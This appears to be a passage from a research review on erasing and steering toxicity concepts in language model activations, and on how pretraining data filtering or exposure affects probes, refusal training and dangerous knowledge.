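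He and colleagues also developed a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately for each value of the useful label. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost with ordinary LEACE. For toxicity, an engineer could equalise the averages of toxic and benign texts separately among texts that mention a group and texts that don't. This should preserve more information about the group, but a classifier could still use mentions of the group to predict toxicity.

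Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) reach a related conclusion for nonlinear erasure in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train an encoder to produce a representation z that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original activation from z and the concept's value. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of the concept, z contains everything in the activation except the concept.

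This guarantee assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything else the activation encodes. If it isn't, no method can both erase the concept completely and preserve the rest completely, although small dependences caused only small losses in Simai and colleagues' simulation. The theory also requires the activation to determine both the concept and the remaining content, but the features don't need separate directions. For example, the activation determines both sport and toxicity even when the cosine between their directions is 0.8.

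Li and colleagues' claim concerns the overlap between unrelated features. In principle, then, correlation in the data is a more basic obstacle to erasure than that overlap. If 4chan posts strengthen the correlation between toxicity and the groups that the forum attacks, they could make erasure harder even while reducing the overlap.

### What linear guardedness doesn't prevent

Even perfect linear guardedness doesn't stop a language model from using information about toxicity. Suppose toxic texts are split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and benign ones between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so the activations linearly guard toxicity. But a text's position still determines whether it is toxic.

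*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) uses an example of this kind to show that a classifier with several possible outputs can recover an erased concept. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a classifier with only two outputs can't. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. If each of the four points favoured a different next word, the choice of word would reveal whether the text was toxic, even after toxicity had been erased from the last layer. If toxicity is erased at an earlier layer, the nonlinear layers that follow may also recover it.

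*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method designed to remove nonlinear traces of a concept as well. It trains an encoder to reduce the dependence between the activations and the concept, using a measure that is zero only when the two are statistically independent. The encoder also learns to keep the activations informative about a useful task. A second step rearranges the result to make the task information easier to preserve, and the method then repeats both steps.

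Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator preserved more useful information when applied to more capable language models, which they credit to better-disentangled representations. This is the closest support for the idea that erasure removes less useful information when entanglement is lower. But more capable models differ in many other ways, such as how strongly they encode the useful task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disentanglement. They also erased social and demographic attributes, such as gender, rather than toxicity.

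### Experiments on toxicity

#### Matching averages in GPT-2

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) argue that erasure is the wrong goal for toxicity. A model that can't distinguish toxic from benign text might write more toxic text. The LEACE column in the table above shows how this could happen. The toxic texts drop from one unit of toxicity to half a unit, but the benign texts rise from zero to half a unit. If only a tenth of the fitting data were toxic, every text would end up with 0.1 units instead. The effect on a model's writing could therefore depend on the proportion of toxic texts in the fitting data.

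Singh and colleagues instead moved only the toxic activations. They proved that the smallest such change that makes the toxic and benign averages equal is to add a constant vector to every toxic activation. This vector is the benign average minus the toxic one, the same difference of means that contrastive activation addition uses. A second version of the method also gives the toxic activations the same covariance as the benign ones.

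They applied both versions to the last layer of GPT-2 large at each generation step where the activation was closer to the toxic average than to the benign one. The model generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored their toxicity. The table also includes DExperts, which steers generation with additional trained models. Maximum toxicity is the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a larger GPT-2 model, so lower values suggest greater fluency.

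| Method | Maximum toxicity | Share rated toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.39 | 25% | 24.66 |
| Equal averages | 0.33 | 16% | 28.00 |
| Equal averages and covariances | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 2% | 27.15 |

Matching the class averages left a good deal of toxicity, and matching the covariances as well reduced it further. This suggests that the class averages don't contain all the information about toxicity, although some of the extra reduction may come from the loss of fluency. DExperts produced less toxic and more fluent text than either version. Singh and colleagues suggest that their directions may have transferred imperfectly, because they were fitted to the last tokens of complete sentences but applied at every step. Their generation experiment doesn't include LEACE, so it doesn't test the warning that erasure could increase toxicity.

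#### Removing a toxic subspace from the weights

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, removed toxic directions from a model's weights, so the edited model needs no intervention while it runs. Their method, ProFS, works as follows:

1. Run matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model, and subtract the non-toxic activation from the toxic one in each pair.
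2. Remove from these differences the direction μ, the average non-toxic activation.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the k directions that account for most of the remaining differences.
4. Project these directions out of the weight matrices that write each MLP's output.

The last step replaces each weight matrix W with (I − P)W, where P is the projection onto the k directions. The edited MLPs can no longer write along those directions, but attention heads still can.

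With 500 sentence pairs and GPT-2, the first two directions in layer 14 corresponded to profanities and insults, the third to words such as "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth to words such as "nation" and "globalization". Removing the first two would therefore target toxic language, while removing all four would also affect how the model writes about opinion and politics. The first two directions both look toxic, which is some evidence that toxicity occupies more than one dimension.

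Uppaal and colleagues interpret these lists as evidence that toxicity has a subspace separate from other concepts. But the method guarantees some of this separation, because singular vectors are always at right angles to each other, as are the orthogonalised directions of Palit and colleagues.

The second step provides better evidence of overlap. Uppaal and colleagues found that the strongest direction in the differences, before they removed μ, was numerically equal to μ, whose closest tokens are "and", "the" and punctuation. Projecting out this direction would therefore have damaged the model's handling of its most common tokens. But the overlap may come from the sentence pairs rather than the model, since toxic sentences and their non-toxic counterparts can differ in how much they resemble typical text.

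Uppaal and colleagues report that ProFS needed far less data than DPO and tolerated mislabelled examples better. They also derived a bound on how far the estimated subspace can be from the true one, and this bound shrinks as the toxic signal grows relative to the noise. Toxic pretraining could therefore make erasure more precise by strengthening the signal, even if it didn't change any overlap. They also argue that ProFS resembles a single step of DPO with the noise removed. DPO worked much better on Li and colleagues' 10% model than on their clean one, so ProFS might also work better on the 10% model.

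#### Training a model to suppress probe directions

Atil and colleagues used toxicity probes for unlearning, or training a finished model to lose an unwanted behaviour. Because the probe directions differed between layers, they used a separate one for each. One training loss is the squared projection of each toxic text's last-token activation onto the layer's probe direction, so minimizing it pushes the projection toward zero. A second loss keeps activations for ordinary text close to those of the original model.

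This reduced toxicity by 6–24% across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An objective designed to remove hazardous knowledge, which pushes activations towards a random direction, reduced it by only 2–3%. Atil and colleagues measured toxicity with their own classifier on the more challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

They combined toxicity and general ability into one score by multiplying the share of non-toxic outputs by MMLU accuracy, corrected for guessing. The score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.32 to 0.34 for Mistral-7B, from 0.43 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.32 to 0.35 for Olmo3-7B. The reduction in toxicity therefore outweighed any loss of knowledge in all four models, though only narrowly in the last three. MMLU doesn't test whether a model can still write about minority groups or in a particular dialect.

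When Atil and colleagues changed one or two layers in Llama, it had almost no effect on toxicity. Changing three or more reduced toxicity more on average. This fits the concern that toxicity is spread through the network, so removing it in one place leaves it available elsewhere. Which layers they changed mattered nearly as much as how many.

However, the training didn't remove the probe directions everywhere. The loss measuring how much of the toxicity direction remains increased sharply in Olmo's late layers and exceeded 80 in some of Qwen's. Both models still became less toxic, so suppressing the probe directions can't fully explain the improvement. A zero projection for toxic text also doesn't guarantee guardedness, because benign text may have a different average projection. Training new probes on the edited models would show how much information about toxicity is left.

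### A test on models with different exposure

None of these studies erased toxicity from models that differ only in how much toxic text they saw during pretraining, though Li and colleagues' twelve models would make this possible. For each model, researchers could fit LEACE layer by layer on the same balanced set of toxic and benign statements, then repeat the erasure with plain projection and with random directions. They should measure the damage on benign text, since a model that has learned more about toxicity should get worse at predicting toxic text once it loses that information.

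Each way in which exposure might change erasure calls for its own measurement:

| Possible effect of more toxic text | Measurement | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| Less overlap with unrelated features | Extra loss from plain projection compared with LEACE | Falls |
| Stronger correlation with attacked groups | Accuracy of probes for those groups after LEACE | Falls |
| More kinds of toxicity | Number of directions needed to explain most differences between matched toxic and benign sentences | Rises |

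All three effects could occur together, so the total damage from erasure might stay the same even if overlap fell. Erasing random directions would show how much damage comes from removing any dimension, and comparing the two training runs for each mixture would roughly indicate how much the results vary by chance. Researchers would also need to score text the models write after erasure, to find out whether removing the distinction between toxic and benign text makes their writing less toxic or, as Singh and colleagues warn, more toxic.

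## Whether the pattern holds for other concepts and other data

If Li and colleagues are right that a feature stays entangled with others when a model has seen few examples of it, the same should happen to any rare topic or fact, not just toxicity. Experiments on other concepts support this only in part. Language models are more likely to represent a fact in a simple linear form if it appears often in their training data. But models that had seen little medical text could still distinguish it from other text, and one of them learned to refuse medical questions more readily than a model trained on all the data. None of these experiments measured the overlap between feature directions.

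### Facts that appear often

The fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet links a subject, a relation and an object. Merullo and colleagues took 25 relations of this kind, such as a country's largest city or a person's mother, and tested whether models compute them linearly. They dropped one, the continent of a landmark, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. For each of the others, they approximated the whole computation from subject to object with one formula:

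o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the activation at the subject in a middle layer, and o is the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the object. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject. Merullo and colleagues estimated them from eight examples per relation by calculating how small changes in s change o.

If the formula captures what the model does, it should also show how to change the model's answer. For example, the researchers edited the activation for Miles Davis so that the formula gave "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The causality score is the share of such edits after which the model itself gives the new answer. A probe's accuracy only measures whether information can be read from the activation, while the causality score also tests whether editing that information changes the model's answer.

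To measure exposure, Merullo and colleagues searched about 2 trillion tokens of training text for sequences that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. A relation's causality score correlated more strongly with how often its pairs occurred together (0.82) than with the counts for subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Scores above 0.9, which the researchers considered nearly perfectly linear, were typical once a relation's pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

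These thresholds held both early and late in training. Relations that passed the threshold within the first 41 billion tokens usually had high scores already, even though the model was still weak overall, so the correlation is less likely to reflect only the model's general improvement as the counts grow.

The relation between stars and their constellations comes closest to what Li and colleagues propose for toxicity. After five worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average in the training data. The model had learned these rare facts, but not in a form that a linear edit could reliably change.

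However, Merullo and colleagues say they can't draw causal conclusions, because that would require pretraining the models again with different frequencies. Common relations may also be simpler, or people may express them in more uniform wording. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation was only 0.42, which could easily arise by chance with so few relations. Counting pairs of words is also a poorer measure of exposure for these relations.

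The correlation also describes whole relations better than individual facts. The researchers used linearity to predict how often a pair occurred together, with mixed results. A predictor fitted to GPT-J and tested on OLMo-7B came within a factor of ten of the true count for 68% of pairs, but guessing the average count would have done so for 67%. A predictor fitted to OLMo-7B and tested on GPT-J did so for 76% of pairs, compared with 57% for guessing the average.

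The thresholds are even harder to apply to toxicity, because toxicity is an attribute of a text rather than a link between two words. As a rough estimate, if the average C4 document has 500 tokens, Li and colleagues' 20 billion tokens contain 40 million documents. Even if only one in 10,000 were toxic, their clean model would have seen 4,000 toxic documents, which matches the threshold for OLMo-1B. By this standard, toxicity should already have a linear direction in the clean model, and adding 4chan text should improve the probes only slightly. That is what Li and colleagues found, but the estimate doesn't explain the large improvement in steering.

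The causality score also doesn't measure side effects. An edit that changes the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument to guitar counts as a success even if it also changes the answer for his birthplace. These results therefore provide little evidence about entanglement, except that a model can represent rare information in a form that is harder to edit.

### Models with little medical training text

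Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did train models on different data. They tried to produce models that knew little medicine but remained good at biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous abilities, which their models were too small to have. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and compared three kinds of filtering:

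- Document filtering deletes every document that a classifier labels as medical.
- Loss masking keeps the medical tokens as context but gives the model no training in predicting them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Token removal was by far the most effective. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the largest model with document filtering. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

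Linear probes distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. Probes did somewhat worse in small models with token filtering, but the gap closed as the models grew. A simple version of Li and colleagues' claim would predict a large gap, since the filtered models had far less exposure to medicine.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the probes detect unfamiliarity. A model trained without medical text can represent such text differently from familiar text without understanding it. Toxicity is harder to detect this way because most toxic statements use words that the model has seen many times in harmless contexts. This is especially true of ToxiGen, which has almost no profanity.

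If this explanation is right, filtered models should have trouble with distinctions within medicine, where everything is unfamiliar to them. Rathi and Radford tested this by training probes to separate neurology texts from infectious disease texts. The probes were substantially less accurate in models with token filtering than in the unfiltered model or the one with document filtering. Document filtering leaves more medical text in the corpus than token filtering does, so the models with the least exposure to medicine had the least separable features within it. But the researchers ran this test only on their smallest models, with 61 million parameters, and the gap might close with size as the other one did.

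#### What scarcity entangles

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how both results can be true.

| Text | Activation, trained on everything | Activation, trained without medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Other subjects | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Neurology | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Infectious disease | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |

The first number separates medical texts from the rest in both models. The second separates the two specialties, neurology and infectious disease, but only in the model trained on everything. The directions for the two specialties are at right angles in that model but identical in the filtered one, where their entanglement is therefore 1, the maximum.

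The two specialties are entangled with each other because they are scarce, but neither is entangled with a common subject such as sport. This agrees with the loss calculations for toy models, in which rare features tend to share dimensions with other rare features. It suggests that in a model trained on clean text, insults, threats and polite bigotry might be hard to tell apart, or might overlap with other language that is rare in C4, such as slang. Steering against toxicity could then suppress slang too, without affecting common topics.

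The probe results don't prove that this happens, because Rathi and Radford measured accuracy rather than the angles between directions, and a noisier signal would also lower accuracy. But their results make it doubtful that limited exposure to a concept generally entangles it with unrelated, common features.

#### Training the models to refuse

Li and colleagues also claim that exposure makes a behaviour easier to control. To test control, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. They then tested the models on new examples of both.

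The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The model with document filtering did worst, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The same topic became easier to control after one kind of filtering and harder after another. A likely reason is that document filtering leaves medical words scattered through the rest of the corpus, so medical language was neither well understood by that model nor clearly unfamiliar to it. According to the classifiers, 77% of documents contained medical tokens, but document filtering removed only 18% of all documents. If every deleted document contained medical tokens, about 70% of the remaining documents did too.

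This can't be the whole explanation, because probes separated medical from other text well in models with document filtering, but refusal training didn't make good use of that information. The form of the refusal also mattered. When the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence, document filtering did only slightly worse than no filtering. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds but don't report a second pretrained model for each method, so some of the differences could come from chance in pretraining.

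Refusing a whole subject is also easier than detoxification. A refusal discards the entire answer, so it doesn't matter whether medicine overlaps with other features of the question. Detoxification has to change only the toxicity of the text and keep its topic, grammar and meaning. Unfamiliarity may therefore be enough for refusing a subject but useless for detoxification.

### Training only on safe text

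*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used data closer to Li and colleagues' subject. The researchers used language models and a trained classifier to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of this text. All the models then received the same kind of instruction tuning, including examples of refusing harmful requests, followed by further training on school mathematics.

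The mathematics problems are harmless, but training on such problems often weakens a model's earlier safety training, so the researchers measured how often each model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
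| The same, plus refusals based on text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest text made the model comply more often. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model never trained on unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This result agrees with that of Li and colleagues, but comes from ordinary web text instead of a single forum.

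However, the difference is only 5 percentage points. With 1,000 test requests, its standard error would be about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs. Selecting the safest text also removes other content, and the researchers acknowledge that this could reduce the model's factual knowledge. Compliance with harmful requests is also not the same as toxic writing, since a model can politely explain how to commit fraud.

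The third row of the table may matter more for developers. The rewritten text covers much of the same material but explains why it is harmful. For example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and child about racism. Models trained on the rewritten text complied less often than models trained on the unchanged text. So even if some exposure to harmful subjects helps, the text itself may not have to be harmful. Li and colleagues didn't try adding text that discusses or condemns toxic language. Such text might make toxicity easier to detect without teaching the model to write it.

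#### When the exposure happens

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same rewritten texts and refusals but varied when models first trained on them. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the safety data from the start, while others first trained on safe text alone for 20% or 60% of the tokens. Another trained only on safe text.

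Sam and colleagues trained linear probes on each model's last layer to separate safe from harmful web text. The earlier in training the safety data started, the better the probes did. This resembles Li and colleagues' finding, but a model that starts earlier also sees more safety data. One that starts 60% of the way through training sees 40% as much as one that starts at the beginning. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone doesn't explain their safety results, because more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. That argument doesn't cover the probes, which did better as the safety data started earlier and its quantity increased.

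The effect on the probes was also slight unless the models were trained with a harm tag, a special token that the researchers inserted at about 5% of the positions in harmful texts and never in safe ones. A model that learns to predict the tag is learning the same distinction that the probe later tests. Most of the gain in separability therefore came from labels and shouldn't count as evidence that exposure to harmful text alone improves it.

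The tag results do, however, show that better separability helps a generation method that relies on it. Sam and colleagues tested SafeBeam, which generates several continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the harm tag. With SafeBeam, the base models (before instruction tuning) were safest if the safety data had been introduced at the start of training, which also gave the best probe results. With ordinary sampling, they were safest if the data had been introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training.

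Even with SafeBeam, the benefit depended on the test. The researchers also attacked the models with an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The models that started at 20% or 60% were much more robust to these attacks than the one that started at the beginning.

The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling. But Sam and colleagues compared it with models trained on their safety data, not with one trained on unfiltered web text, so their results don't independently confirm the increase from 38.8% to 43.8% that Maini and colleagues found.

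### Knowledge and propensities

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter deleted any document with at least two terms from a list, removing 8% of the main corpus and 9% of the text for the final stage of training. The filtered models kept their general abilities, but they performed at chance on questions about the removed material when the researchers scored each possible answer separately.

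They used this format because ordinary multiple-choice tests can be misleading. On the original version of their test, a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models resisted relearning the missing subject through up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text about it. The safeguards they added to finished models for comparison failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid those safeguards, but had no effect on the filtered models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a similar advantage for medicine.

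One way to reconcile these results with those of Li and colleagues is to distinguish knowledge from propensities. Knowledge consists of particular facts and procedures, such as which mutations make a virus spread through the air. If the training data omit these, a model can't easily infer them from the rest. A propensity is a tendency, such as to insult people or comply with harmful requests. A model can learn the ingredients of an insult from ordinary text, so filtering may leave it able to produce insults but poor at recognising them. On this view, developers should filter out dangerous knowledge, but let a model learn about behaviour they want it to recognise and avoid. Rathi and Radford draw a similar line between capabilities such as medicine and "fuzzy" characteristics such as toxicity.

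The filtered models' use of new information fits this distinction. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, so they could still read and use text about facts they lacked. Models need even less information from the prompt to produce toxic text, and Li and colleagues' clean model produced a lot of it after ToxiGen prompts.

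But filtering does reduce a propensity when developers do nothing else. Exposure helped Li and colleagues' models only after a further step such as steering, and only up to a point. The distinction leaves much unexplained, including why there should be a best amount of exposure.

The distinction between knowledge and behaviour also doesn't explain the refusal results for medicine. Refusing is a behaviour, so the distinction suggests that exposure to medicine should make refusal easier to teach. But removing medical tokens made refusal easier to teach, while document filtering made refusals less selective, even though both methods removed the same kind of knowledge.

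Toxicity has elements of both propensity and knowledge. Profanity and open insults may behave more like a propensity. Coded bigotry may behave more like knowledge, because understanding a coded slur or a backhanded compliment requires knowing particular words and stereotypes. A filter could remove that knowledge just as it removes facts about viruses.

The studies also used different tests. Studies of knowledge measured how hard it was to teach a model what it had missed, and studies of behaviour measured how well the model responded to attempts at control. Researchers could apply the first test to toxicity by fine-tuning Li and colleagues' clean models on toxic text. The clean models should quickly become as toxic as the models pretrained on 4chan posts if toxicity is a propensity, but they should catch up slowly if it depends on knowledge they lack, as the models without biological knowledge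 did.

Familiarity with a subject's language can also raise test scores without adding knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology texts deliberately filled with errors, hoping to make the models even less knowledgeable. Fine-tuning on these texts often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more attuned to biology, which helped them find shortcuts in the questions. The 4chan posts could have improved results on ToxiGen in the same way.

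### Larger models and ordinary web text

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Li and colleagues' experiment with larger models, or one that varies the share of toxic documents within ordinary web text. The closest substitute is Maini and colleagues' comparison of models trained on unfiltered and safe-only text, which used a pretraining budget about 30 times the size of Li and colleagues' C4 sample. But it has only two levels of exposure, and they didn't report how well probes could separate harmful text in either model. Sam and colleagues reported probe results, but not for a model trained on unfiltered text.

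Whether the benefit persists at scale may depend on whether the number of toxic documents matters or their share of the corpus. At one toxic document in 10,000, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens would contain about 600,000 of them, while Li and colleagues' corpus of 20 billion tokens would contain 4,000. If a fixed number is enough, as the thresholds for facts suggest, large models already see enough toxic documents in lightly filtered text, and adding more should help little. Those thresholds also seem to fall as models grow, though Merullo and colleagues warn that three models are too few to confirm this. If the share matters, as it does in the toy models of superposition, the benefit could persist at any size.

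Researchers could test this with the safety scores of Maini and colleagues. They could hold the clean text constant and add different amounts of high-scoring web documents, then repeat the experiment with a much larger clean corpus. Because these documents come from many websites, the models would be less likely to learn one forum's style and favourite targets as if they were toxicity. The scores cover many kinds of harm, including fraud and hacking, so researchers would also need to select for toxicity.

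Researchers could test entanglement without any new pretraining, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, which are several times larger than Li and colleagues'. If Li and colleagues' account is right, the direction for the removed biology should overlap more with unrelated features, such as sport, in the filtered models. If scarce features mainly overlap with each other, it should overlap more with other parts of the removed material instead. Researchers could also compute the causality score for biological facts in both kinds of model, which would allow the comparison between different training data that Merullo and colleagues lacked.
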